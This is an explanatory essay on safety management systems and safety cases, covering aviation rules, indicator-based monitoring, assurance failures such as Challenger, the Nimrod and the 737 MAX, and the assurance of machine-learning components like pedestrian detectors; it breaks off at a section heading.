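The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, keeps its safety management standards in Annex 19 to the convention on international civil aviation. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) contains the latest version, with an applicability date of 26 November 2026. It divides a safety management system into four components:

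| Component | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| Safety policy, objectives and resources | Set safety objectives, make one executive accountable, appoint a safety manager, coordinate emergency plans and keep records |
| Safety risk management | Identify hazards, then assess and control their risks |
| Safety assurance | Measure safety performance, manage changes and improve the system itself |
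| Safety promotion | Train staff, tell them about hazards and explain why procedures change |

In a safety management system, "safety assurance" has a narrower meaning than in the rest of the field. It means checking that a control works in service, after risk management has predicted that the control will make a risk acceptable.

The American rule, eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* (2015), has the same four components and specifies the required checks. A company must monitor its operations and their environment, audit its processes, investigate incidents and run a confidential system for employees to report hazards. It must then compare its safety performance with its objectives. If it finds a new hazard or a control that doesn't work, it must return to risk management. Scheduled airlines had to meet the current version by May 2025. Existing charter operators and many aircraft manufacturers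 have until May 2027.

Neither text states how confident a company must be that its controls work. ICAO used to ask each country to set an "acceptable level of safety performance" for its aviation system, but countries struggled to do so. The new version replaces this with more basic requirements for managing performance.

### One hazard round the loop

Denney and Pai (2024) apply this process to an example hazard, using illustrative numbers, in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. An aircraft steers itself along the runway centreline while taxiing. A neural network estimates its position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. The hazard is that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline and runs off the side of the runway, perhaps because the markings are obscured.

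One control disengages the neural network once the aircraft has strayed by a set amount. Before the aircraft entered service, this control worked in 24 of 32 tests, so the engineers estimated that it works 75% of the time. The approved baseline, which also accounts for other controls such as emergency braking, is an estimated 1.6 in 100,000 chance of leaving the runway for each taxi operation at dusk, in poor visibility and on a wet surface.

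Checking that baseline from accident records alone would take about 190,000 accident-free taxi operations in those conditions, by the zero-failure rule. The operator can learn faster by monitoring the control with a safety performance indicator, which specifies what to measure, a threshold, and the amount of operation over which to measure it. Here the limit is two failed disengagements in ten taxi operations.

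Suppose the operator wants to clear the runway faster and lets the aircraft stray further before the control acts. In the next ten operations, the control fails four times by the original standard. That breaches the threshold, and an investigation should trace the failures to the new setting. Analysts then add the ten results to the 32 tests, which lowers the control's estimated success rate to 30 in 42, or 71%. They also raise the estimated chance of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%. The chance of leaving the runway rises to 2.4 in 100,000, about 1.5 times the baseline. Managers must then decide whether to restore the old setting, add another control or accept the higher risk.

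Ten operations are too few for a reliable alarm. A control that still worked 75% of the time would breach this threshold by chance in 47% of ten-operation periods, while one that had deteriorated to 60% would not breach it in 17% of them. A longer period would reduce both errors, but the operator would have to wait longer for a warning.

The revised estimate also depends on what counts as a demand on the control. Denney and Pai count the six operations without a failure as successes for the control, but not as occasions when the markings were obscured. If the control acted in all ten operations, the markings were presumably obscured in all ten, and the risk has roughly doubled. If the control was needed in only four, it failed in all four. An operator has to settle such definitions before collecting the data.

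### What the safety case contributes

Four failed disengagements mean little without the safety case, which sets out how this control helps to keep the aircraft on the runway and how well it has to work. The case also includes assumptions, such as the 5% chance of obscured markings, and the operator can use the management system to check whether they still hold in service.

Denney and Pai want every measurable claim in the argument to have an indicator, and every indicator to have a place in the argument. A measurable claim without an indicator can become false without anyone noticing, and an indicator with no matching claim may be measuring something that doesn't affect the risk.

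Some claims are hard to measure. For example, no count of events can show that the list of hazards is complete. Confidential reports and incident investigations are more useful for checking this claim, because a pilot or mechanic may describe a hazard that the engineers never considered. The engineers should treat such a report as a defeater for the safety case, even if every indicator is within its threshold.

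### Practical drift

After the operator relaxed the control, the estimated risk rose by half but stayed in the risk matrix's broad "low" category. A manager who looked only at the category would have seen no change.

Denney and Pai then suppose that the operator also lets the aircraft stray further before emergency braking starts. The chance of leaving the runway rises to 24 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the baseline and too high to be acceptable. Yet at that level of risk, an operator would have a 79% chance of completing 1,000 taxi operations without an accident. In that case, the operator would see aircraft clearing the runway faster and nobody hurt, even though two claims in the safety case were no longer true.

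Practical drift occurs when everyday compromises gradually reduce a system's safety margins while it still seems to be performing well. This can happen without anyone intending to weaken safety. Denney and Pai compare it to keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit, which isn't always dangerous but is generally riskier. They treat drift separately from changes in the environment, such as worse weather, because it comes from changes inside the system.

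The proposed remedy is dynamic assurance, which means continued, justified confidence that a system's operating risk is consistent with the approved baseline. The approach tracks the ratio of the current risk estimate to the baseline, because a steady rise can reveal drift before the risk changes category. Under this approach, operators must also keep counting failures by the original standard after they relax a control. If the operator had redefined failure to suit the new setting, some or all of the four failures could have disappeared from the record.

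However, the revised estimate can be slow to respond to changes because it gives each pre-service test the same weight as each new operation, although those tests measured the control at its old setting. If the engineers had run 320 tests with the same 75% success rate, the same four failures in ten operations would have lowered the estimate only to 74.5%. More testing before approval therefore makes the estimate less sensitive to later changes. Denney and Pai's software also carries forward only the average of each estimate, so the final risk comes without a range, though they plan to add one.

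### A faster response to bad news

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* deals with slow updates by penalising failures immediately. It uses subjective logic to express opinions as belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The test case is software that detects traffic cones so that a car can recognise roadworks.

The method needs an opinion from before deployment and a stream of indicator results afterwards. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. These counts give 0.956 belief in the claim about its performance, and the researchers added some uncertainty in case the test data were poor. In operation, the indicator counts a frame of video as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Every ten frames, the method turns the count into an opinion about whether the indicator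 holds, then updates the claim:

$$\omega' = \neg\,\omega_{\text{SPI}} \boxtimes (\omega \oplus \omega_{\text{SPI}})$$

Here ω is the current opinion about the claim, and ω_SPI is the new opinion about the indicator. The symbol ⊕ pools the two as independent evidence, which reduces uncertainty. The negation sign swaps the indicator's belief and disbelief, so that violations count against the claim. The symbol ⊠ then moves some belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. A set of ten frames without violations therefore raises belief slightly, and a violation lowers it immediately.

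The size of the penalty can be illustrated by starting from the test counts alone and assuming that the share of belief moved equals the indicator's disbelief. One violation in ten frames gives the indicator a disbelief of 1/12, so belief in the claim falls from 0.956 to about 0.88. Adding the ten results to the test counts instead would have left it at 0.956. After ten sets of ten frames with one violation each, belief is about 0.41, even though the detector has met its threshold in nine frames out of ten.

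A figure like that is best understood as an alarm that is sensitive to failures and slow to reset, not as the probability that the claim is true. The researchers acknowledge that the rule departs from Bayesian updating, because they want it to respond quickly to danger. They suggest that operators act only when a fall in confidence persists, rather than react to every brief dip.

The researchers ran the detector in a driving simulator. In a scene where cones partly hid one another, belief in the claim fell when the detector missed several, then recovered slowly. Across three other scenarios, belief fell where violations accumulated and rose where there were none, and a shorter night-time drive left more uncertainty because it supplied little data. The rule behaved as intended, but the researchers didn't test whether the resulting confidence was accurate or would have warned anyone in time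 to prevent a crash.

The threshold in the example is too lenient. A detector that missed four cones in ten in every frame would never violate the indicator, and each set of frames without a violation would raise belief in a claim that depends on the detector finding 96% of cones. The method also assumes that each set of ten frames is independent of the next, but consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so the evidence accumulates faster than it should.

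The indicator is also harder to measure on a real road than in the simulator, which has the position of every cone. A car cannot count the cones it has missed, so its operator would need another source for that count, such as a second sensor or people who review recordings. Any errors in that source would affect the indicator.

### What an audit can show

An auditor of the self-steering aircraft's operator can find out whether staff count failed disengagements, whether anyone investigated the breach, and whether managers acted on the result. These findings are useful evidence about how the operator will respond to future problems, but they don't show whether the chance of leaving the runway is 2.4 in 100,000, because that depends on the aircraft, the runway and the quality of the analysis. Two operators with equally good management systems could have very different risks because one flies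 a worse-designed aircraft.

An audit that finds problems can tell us more about a product than one that finds none. If the auditor finds that nobody has looked at a safety indicator for a year, any claim in the safety case that relies on monitoring it is no longer supported. A clean audit shows only that the monitoring took place, so someone still has to examine the safety case and the data to judge the risk.

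Audit results may be a poor guide to accidents. A 1996 study of hazardous process industries in Europe found that scores from a standard audit tool did not predict injuries that kept people off work or leaks of dangerous material. This is one old study of one tool, so it doesn't rule out that a better audit could predict them.

### Management systems for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies the management-system model to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. An organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society, choose controls, and justify any it leaves out. It also has to monitor the results, audit itself and hold management reviews. The evidence is largely records showing that it did these things. The standard doesn't set a failure rate or a test score for any AI system, and a certificate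 covers the organisation's management system, not its products.

The European Union's AI Act is law, and its requirements deal more directly with the product. Article 17 requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to have a quality management system. This must include written procedures for testing the AI system, managing data and risks, monitoring the system after release and reporting serious incidents. The provider must also keep technical documentation for each system, including its test results. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, the assessor examines the quality management system and the technical documentation separately, so a good management system cannot replace evidence about the product. But for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, providers do the assessment themselves.

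Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, these duties were to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, because the supporting technical standards were behind schedule.

Neither the standard nor Article 17 requires a provider to state how confident it is that a risk is acceptably low, so a provider could meet both without having a safety case. But the monitoring that both require could supply the data to keep a safety case up to date, if the provider chooses indicators that match its claims.

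### Do management systems reduce accidents?

The best evidence comes from ordinary workplace injuries, which are common enough to count. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied American workplaces certified to the health and safety standard OHSAS 18001 between 1995 and 2016. They matched these with similar uncertified workplaces and compared how injuries changed in each group. Certification reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%. Workplaces that sought certification were already safer than comparable ones, so a simple comparison of injury rates would have exaggerated the benefit.

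In Ontario, Macpherson and colleagues used a similar design to compare 346 certified firms with 310 others between 2009 and 2020. The rate of injuries that led to lost working time fell 28% more in the certified firms, with a 95% interval of 16% to 37%. The rate of less serious injuries fell no further than in the other firms. One possible explanation is that certified firms brought injured workers back sooner, which would move some injuries into the less serious category without preventing any. But the most serious injuries also fell by 20%, and those are harder to reclassify. The benefit appeared mainly in larger construction firms, with none in small firms or outside construction. The researchers warn that the firms that chose certification may have differed in ways they couldn't measure.

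The Partnership for Work, Health and Safety, a research group, has evaluated certification schemes in four Canadian provinces, including Ontario. In all four, certified firms had lower injury rates, though the size of the difference depended on the industry, the firm and the audit tool. The evidence for a newer voluntary programme in Ontario is weaker so far. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) followed 1,680 participating firms for 48 months and found "some evidence" of an effect on injuries that led to time off work, particularly after excluding COVID-19 claims.

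In a Korean study, *The consequences of ISO 45001*, Joo and Baek (2023) matched workplaces certified to the successor of OHSAS 18001 with uncertified ones. The certified workplaces had a more safety-friendly environment, but injuries and deaths did not differ significantly between the two groups. Joo and Baek point out that a workplace can be certified without improving its safety performance. Their data came from a single survey in 2021, so they couldn't tell whether injuries fell after certification. If workplaces with poor safety records were more likely to seek certification, the comparison could have hidden an improvement.

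Together, these studies make it likely that management systems prevent some workplace injuries, at least in larger firms and dangerous trades. They are much weaker evidence that the systems prevent disasters. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for Australia's transport accident investigator, found 37 relevant studies among 2,009 articles. Only 14 concerned rare, catastrophic accidents, and only four of those used objective measures of safety instead of people's own reports. Just one of the 37 was a randomised trial, and it didn't measure safety outcomes. Thomas concluded that management systems appear to reduce accidents, but the studies differed on which components matter most.

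More research of the same kind would be unlikely to fill the gap. *Safety Management Systems*, from the ITF, an intergovernmental transport organisation, attributes the difficulty to a lack of suitable statistics. Even perfect records might not be enough for disasters, because airlines and nuclear operators have far too few of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in accidents, researchers would need two equally large groups of companies, with about 350 accidents in the group without management systems and 280 in the group with them.

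Companies cannot safely use minor injuries to measure the risk of a disaster, because a low injury rate may be a poor guide to that risk. One American study of several industries, cited in Thomas's review, found no real relationship between everyday safety performance and catastrophic accidents. An airline trying to prevent runway accidents has better reason to track failed disengagements than minor injuries, because its safety case explains how failed disengagements could lead to a runway accident.

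## Is the confidence that assurance gives warranted?

One way to test confidence in risk estimates is to have several teams assess the same system and compare their answers. If every team is confident and the answers differ widely, much of that confidence is misplaced. Agreement is less conclusive, because teams that use the same data and methods can make the same mistakes.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

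Seven European teams took part in such a comparison between 1998 and 2001, in a project named ASSURANCE. Each analysed the same ammonia storage plant, which held up to 15,000 tonnes in a refrigerated tank and another 1,000 tonnes in ten pressurised tanks. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, compared the teams' estimates of how often eleven accidents would happen. Six teams gave numbers, and the highest estimate for an accident was between 12 and 25,000 times the lowest. The teams then agreed on some common assumptions and recalculated. The table gives five of the eleven accidents:

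| Accident | First estimates, per year | Highest divided by lowest | After sharing assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 600 |
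| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 50 |

At least two of the six first estimates for the truck's arm must have been off by more than a factor of ten, whatever the true frequency was.

Much of the disagreement had mundane causes. The teams assumed different lengths for the 10-inch pipe, from 10 to 900 metres, and some ignored that parts of the plant were idle for much of the year. They took failure rates from different databases, or different rates from the same database, and they counted different causes of failure. They had also visited the plant only once, and the project had defined some of the accidents ambiguously. Once all the teams assumed 10 metres of pipe and the same hours of use, their estimates for the 10-inch pipe nearly agreed.

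The truck's arm was harder to assess. One team divided the accident into four causes, including a truck moving off by mistake, and found data for only one. It guessed the other three, and those guesses largely determined its result. Without that team, the highest estimate would be 40 times the lowest. But the outlying team was not necessarily the one that was wrong, because a lack of data about trucks driving off is no reason to leave out that cause.

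Lauridsen and colleagues say the remaining differences were mostly a factor of 10 to 100. Their table contains a further exception, the rupture of a truck's tank. One team's second estimate for this rupture was over 600 times its first, which raised the overall ratio from about 150 to 3,100. The report doesn't explain this, and it may be a misprint.

The teams also disagreed about how much harm an accident would do. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall still held the liquid. Their estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate if a ship's tank spilled it onto water ranged from 8% to 60%. These differences matter for planning where people may live. The area in which a resident would face a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death had an average radius of 125 metres in one analysis and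 1,310 metres in another, making the larger area about 110 times the size of the smaller.

The six teams agreed much more closely on the order of likelihood of the accidents. Four ranked the ship's unloading arm as most likely, and all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as least likely or nearly so. The seventh team ranked accidents by how many independent failures each would require, without considering how probable those failures were. It put the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least likely.

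Wide disagreement between teams would do less harm if each team gave a suitably wide error range. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which individual teams' error ranges were much narrower than the spread of the teams' estimates.

### The Lewis review

Reviewers found the same weakness in the Reactor Safety Study, a pioneering American analysis of nuclear accidents. The 1975 study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Operating experience could not confirm this. The largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which by the zero-failure rule supports only an upper bound of about 1 in 100 per reactor per year. Support for the study's lower estimate came entirely from logic diagrams of how components might fail.

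The Nuclear Regulatory Commission formed a review group in response to Congressman Morris Udall's misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not determine whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low. They were "certain that the error bands are understated", but could not say by how much. Harold Lewis, the group's chairman, said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

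The reviewers blamed thin data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty across the stages of the calculation. They found some errors that understated the risk and others that overstated it. Rasmussen's group had probably underestimated common-cause failures and might have missed some accident sequences. But it had also left out operators' ability to improvise in an emergency and used cautious assumptions taken from regulation. Nobody knew how to weigh these errors against one another.

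An understated range can also make the risk itself too low, because doubt raises the average. Suppose the middle estimate is 1 in 20,000 and there is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 5 of it. With a bell curve over the logarithm, the average is about 1 in 12,000. If the factor should have been 50, the average is about 1 in 1,200, although the middle estimate has not moved. (Both factors are invented.)

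Science Applications, Inc. did not accept that the direction of the error was unknowable. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, and could not be too low by more than a factor of 4. It also found the error ranges too small, most likely by a factor of 13. Both reviews therefore found that Rasmussen's group had been too confident in its estimate, though they disagreed about the estimate itself.

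Lewis and colleagues still thought the method was sound and wanted the regulator to use it more, mainly to compare accidents with one another. (One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever give high confidence in a figure well below the limit set by experience.) They complained that the regulator paid too little attention to three contributors to risk that Rasmussen's group had found important: small leaks of coolant, disturbances during operation, and human error. Six months later, all three combined in the accident at Three Mile Island, where about half of a reactor's core melted.

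As with the ammonia plant, the comparison between accidents was more useful than the absolute figures. The comparison helps engineers decide what to fix first, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether the total risk is acceptable.

### Challenger

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, but that record alone supports only an upper bound of about 1 in 8 on the chance of loss per flight. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

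The launch relied on the false assumption that rubber seals in the booster rockets would hold on a cold morning. Hot gas had damaged seals on several earlier flights, and managers had come to accept the damage because every shuttle had come back. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which the seals had flown. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers.

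The managers had looked for a link with temperature only among flights with damaged seals, where none was obvious. The commission added the flights without damage. Seals were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.

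The figure of 1 in 100,000 had little basis, but the launch decision didn't depend on it. The more serious faults were in the argument, where survival counted as proof of a safety margin, and in the organisation, where managers expected the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe when they should have asked for proof that it was safe.

### The Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, prepared largely by the manufacturer, BAE Systems. It covered the hazard that investigators later thought most likely to have caused the fire, fuel leaking onto a very hot air duct, and classed the risk as tolerable.

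That judgement relied on classing fuel leaks as "improbable", meaning expected on only one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet. The air force's board of inquiry found an average of about 40 fuel leaks a year. Few of those leaks can have been next to a hot duct, but the maintenance records plainly contradicted the classification.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. He also found that BAE Systems left over 40% of the hazards open and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, gave its support without properly checking the work. The estimate of leaks was wrong, but it went uncorrected because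 three organisations each had a reason not to look closely.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. False readings from a single sensor activated it on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had claimed that an unintended activation in normal flight would be a "major" failure, two grades below "catastrophic". This severity rating allowed less demanding requirements for the system's reliability. It depended on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator without reproducing the false sensor reading. On the real flights, that reading also set off several other warnings, which made the cause much harder to recognise.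 A congressional inquiry reported that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an activation in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic.

With the Boeing 737 MAX, the error began in the risk estimate, because the severity of the failure was judged from a test that left out what made it dangerous. The safety argument was reasonable if pilots would respond in time. The organisations involved then failed to catch the error. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. After the first crash, the FAA calculated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one and did not act in time to prevent a second crash.

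### Safety work that cannot reveal a problem

Drew Rae and Rob Alexander describe a general form of this failure in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017). They call it "probative blindness" when a safety activity makes people more confident without giving them a matching amount of knowledge about the system. The people doing the work may be honest and diligent, but the activity would have produced much the same result if the system had been dangerous.

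Bayes' theorem shows how much unjustified confidence a company can gain by overestimating its safety review. Suppose 90% of its designs are sound, and every sound design passes the review. Managers believe the review catches nine in ten dangerous designs, so they are about 99% confident in a design that passes. If the review really catches only one in ten, they should be about 91% confident. The chance that a passed design is dangerous is then about eight times what they think, even though nobody made a mistake in the review.

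Boeing's simulator tests fit this description, because they could not show how pilots would cope with a confusing set of alarms. The work on the Nimrod also fits, because the people who did it had largely decided the answer beforehand. Challenger is different, because Thiokol's engineers did find the problem. Their managers overruled them, so more analysis would not have helped.

The practical remedy is to ask, before any safety activity begins, which result would stop or delay the project. If nobody can name one, the activity cannot provide assurance. Companies can also measure how many errors a review catches by planting known ones in the material, as engineers do to check a test oracle.

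### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who write safety cases, because their task is to show that a system is safe, tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She uses the Nimrod as an example. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. She also points out how little evidence there is that safety cases work.

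Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this bias is a natural concern, and answer it by searching systematically for defeaters. They also warn against overcorrecting, because excessive caution can fill a safety case with unnecessary evidence and lead regulators to reject good systems.

Leveson's objection is strong against safety cases written after everyone has decided to use the system, but weaker as a reason to prefer other methods of certification. The 737 MAX passed a certification process based on detailed rules and required analyses, despite an untested assumption about pilots. Any developer who has to satisfy a regulator has a motive to interpret evidence favourably, whatever form the submission takes.

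Searching for defeaters can also become a formality. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate even numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording the assumptions behind each decision to dismiss a doubt, so that reviewers can reopen the decision if circumstances change. With such a record, a reviewer of the Nimrod might have compared the judgement of "improbable" with the number of leaks in the maintenance log.

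### Independent review

Outside reviewers can correct bias only if they read the work and can follow it. QinetiQ's support for the Nimrod safety case did harm because it gave the ministry a reason to stop worrying. Many people wanted to check the Reactor Safety Study, but Lewis and colleagues found it "inscrutable", with calculations that were very hard to trace from beginning to end. This was one reason they considered its peer review inadequate.

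The reviewers also wrote that the debate about reactor safety had damaged review. A "peer comment" had come to mean anything anyone wrote about the subject, so serious criticism got lost. Some of the regulator's staff had responded by defending everything, including a calculation the reviewers considered indefensible. An organisation under constant attack may struggle to recognise valid criticism.

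### A test at the Large Hadron Collider

The best-documented evidence about searching for defeaters comes from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The collider's machine protection system detects unstable particle beams and diverts them into graphite blocks before they can damage the machine. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues built an assurance case for this system from 12 public documents.

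The work took 92 working days. Even at $2,000 a day, it would have cost less than 0.1% of the roughly $200 million that CERN spent on the protection system. The finished case had 506 elements, of which 105 were defeaters (doubts about the argument). Three senior CERN experts reviewed the case and agreed that 104 of these doubts were relevant. The public documents already covered 94 of the 104 at least in part. (The paper gives 95, but its own categories add up to 94.) The documents did not address the other ten in detail.

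Viger and colleagues summarise the result with precision and recall. The experts confirmed all 102 doubts that the team had marked as relevant, so precision was 100%. The experts also added one new doubt, turned three of the team's claims into doubts, and found that two doubts the team had dismissed were relevant. The team had therefore correctly identified 102 of the 108 known relevant doubts, a recall of 94%.

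The 94% doesn't measure how many doubts the team missed, because the total leaves out any that the experts also missed. The experts were reviewing the team's list, which probably directed their attention to the same parts of the system. A better test would have a second team search without seeing the first list. Suppose it found 50 relevant doubts, 40 of which were among the first team's 102. This would imply that the first team had found about 80% of the relevant doubts, or 102 of about 128. Even that total would be too low if some doubts are hard for everyone to find.

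The study also doesn't establish that the ten doubts were new to CERN, which has internal documents that the team didn't use. It reports no change to the collider as a result. Three of the four people who built the case work for Critical Systems Labs, which specialises in assurance cases and had audited parts of the protection system between 2009 and 2012. Viger and colleagues expect lower precision and recall for less mature systems.

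Four engineers wrote separate branches of the argument, and while discussing defeaters they found six places where one branch depended on another. For example, the equipment that absorbs the beam can do so safely only if the beam has its normal density, which a different subsystem monitors. Nobody could have settled whether the beam would be absorbed safely by examining the absorbing equipment alone. Boeing's assessment of MCAS similarly depended on how pilots would respond to the rest of the cockpit.

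### What practitioners do

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners about how they decide whether an assurance case deserves confidence. All had contributed to real cases. The researchers asked a structured set of questions and sorted the answers into themes.

The most common approaches were peer review, searching for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. One participant described finding about 25 problems by searching for defeaters. Most participants disliked numerical methods, citing the extra work, the lack of guidance, the subjective inputs and the difficulty of interpreting the result. Some also distrusted the methods, which is reasonable because Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from some of the techniques they examined.

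Diemert and colleagues selected people for their experience, not at random, so the interviews are better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are. The account of 25 problems is one person's recollection, and it doesn't show that a different kind of review would have missed them. Diemert also co-wrote the collider study, so the two sources are not fully independent. The interviews suggest that confidence in most real cases rests on people's judgement of the argument. Neither the 19 interviewees nor the researchers could say how often such judgements are right.

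### The missing record

Answering that question would require a list of accepted safety claims, including the ones that held. For each claim, the list would need to include the promised failure rate, how confident the assessors were, how long the system ran and what happened. If assessors were 99% confident in each of 300 independent claims, about three should prove false. If 12 did, the assessors would almost certainly have been overconfident, because the chance of 12 or more would be less than 1 in 10,000 if their confidence were warranted.

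Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to do this kind of study, and they want data on how far particular assurance techniques and arguments can be trusted. They suggest that carefully demonstrated claims usually seem not to be dangerously wrong. This is plausible for airliners, but they offer it as an impression rather than a measurement.

A record of which safety claims proved false would take a long time to become complete. If engineers claim one failure in a billion hours and the true rate is a hundred times higher, the fleet will run for ten million hours, on average, before the first failure, and a single failure would not reveal the true rate. Large errors would therefore appear in the record first, and the number of false claims it lists would always be a lower bound. Near misses and later analyses can expose errors sooner, but only where companies report them.

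Most of what people know about failed assurance comes from famous accidents. Challenger, the Nimrod and the 737 MAX became case studies because confidence in them was misplaced, so they cannot show how often confidence is misplaced. Investigators also examine a failed system's paperwork far more thoroughly than anyone examines a working system's. Finding careless safety cases behind nine in ten disasters would be little evidence that carelessness contributes to disasters if nine in ten of all safety cases were equally careless.

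Histories of disasters also leave out the accidents that safety assurance prevented. Rasmussen's group found that a problem with check valves was the main contributor to the chance of a core melt in the pressurised-water reactor it studied. By 1978 the problem had received attention at every reactor where it applied. That may have prevented an accident, but nobody can know.

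## Can AI systems be assured in the same way?

Engineers already assure some AI systems with methods close to those they use for reactors and aircraft. Each of these systems has one narrow job, such as detecting pedestrians so that a car can brake or finding disease in a photograph of an eye. General-purpose models, which write software, operate websites and answer questions on almost any subject, are much harder to assure because nobody can list everything they might do.

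### A pedestrian detector

Engineers can specify what a flight-control computer must do more completely than anyone can describe what a pedestrian looks like. So to build a pedestrian detector, developers collect thousands of labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the detector until its answers mostly match the labels. The finished detector contains no rule for "person carrying an umbrella" that a reviewer could read and correct.

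A pedestrian detector's reliability also depends on the mix of scenes it processes. Suppose a detector finds 97% of pedestrians by day and 80% at night (invented figures), and a tenth of the test pictures show night scenes. It finds 95.3% of pedestrians in the test. In a city where half the encounters happen at night, it finds only 88.5% and misses pedestrians almost two and a half times as often as it did in the test.

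Frequent updates also make assurance harder, because retraining can change every number in the detector at once. A new version may do better on average but worse at detecting wheelchair users. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many products depend on another company's model. If the supplier changes that model without notice, the product may no longer be using the version that passed the assessment.

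In 2021, Hawkins, Habli and other researchers at York published a method for assuring such components, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It starts from the hazards of the whole vehicle. For example, a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour needs about 37 metres to stop if it takes one second to react and then brakes hard. The engineers turn this into a requirement for the detector, such as finding a stated share of pedestrians at 40 metres. They then have to show that the training pictures cover the conditions in which the car will drive, justify how they trained the detector, test it on pictures its developers did not use, and check it again once it is in the car. Each stage adds an argument and supporting evidence to the safety case.

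It is hard to set the share of pedestrians that the detector must find. Suppose the car brakes if the detector sees a pedestrian in any of five successive images, and the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in a single image. If the misses are independent, it will miss someone in all five images about three times in 10 million. But a person in unusual clothing may be just as hard to recognise in the fifth image as in the first, and in the worst case the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in all five. The test therefore has to measure misses over whole encounters, which takes much more data than counting them in single images.

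Markus Borg and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They kept the setting very simple and added a second program that rejects camera images too different from the training images. Their case shows that engineers can follow the method all the way from identifying hazards to testing the system. It doesn't give a failure rate for real roads, and results from simulated images might not hold there.

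Car standards have changed in the same direction. ISO 26262 deals with faults, but a detector can miss a pedestrian even when nothing in it is broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a function that works as designed but is not good enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ideas to AI in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument that includes an argument about the data. None of these standards gives developers a formula for deriving a failure rate from good data, so the evidence still has to come from tests and operation.

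### An eye test

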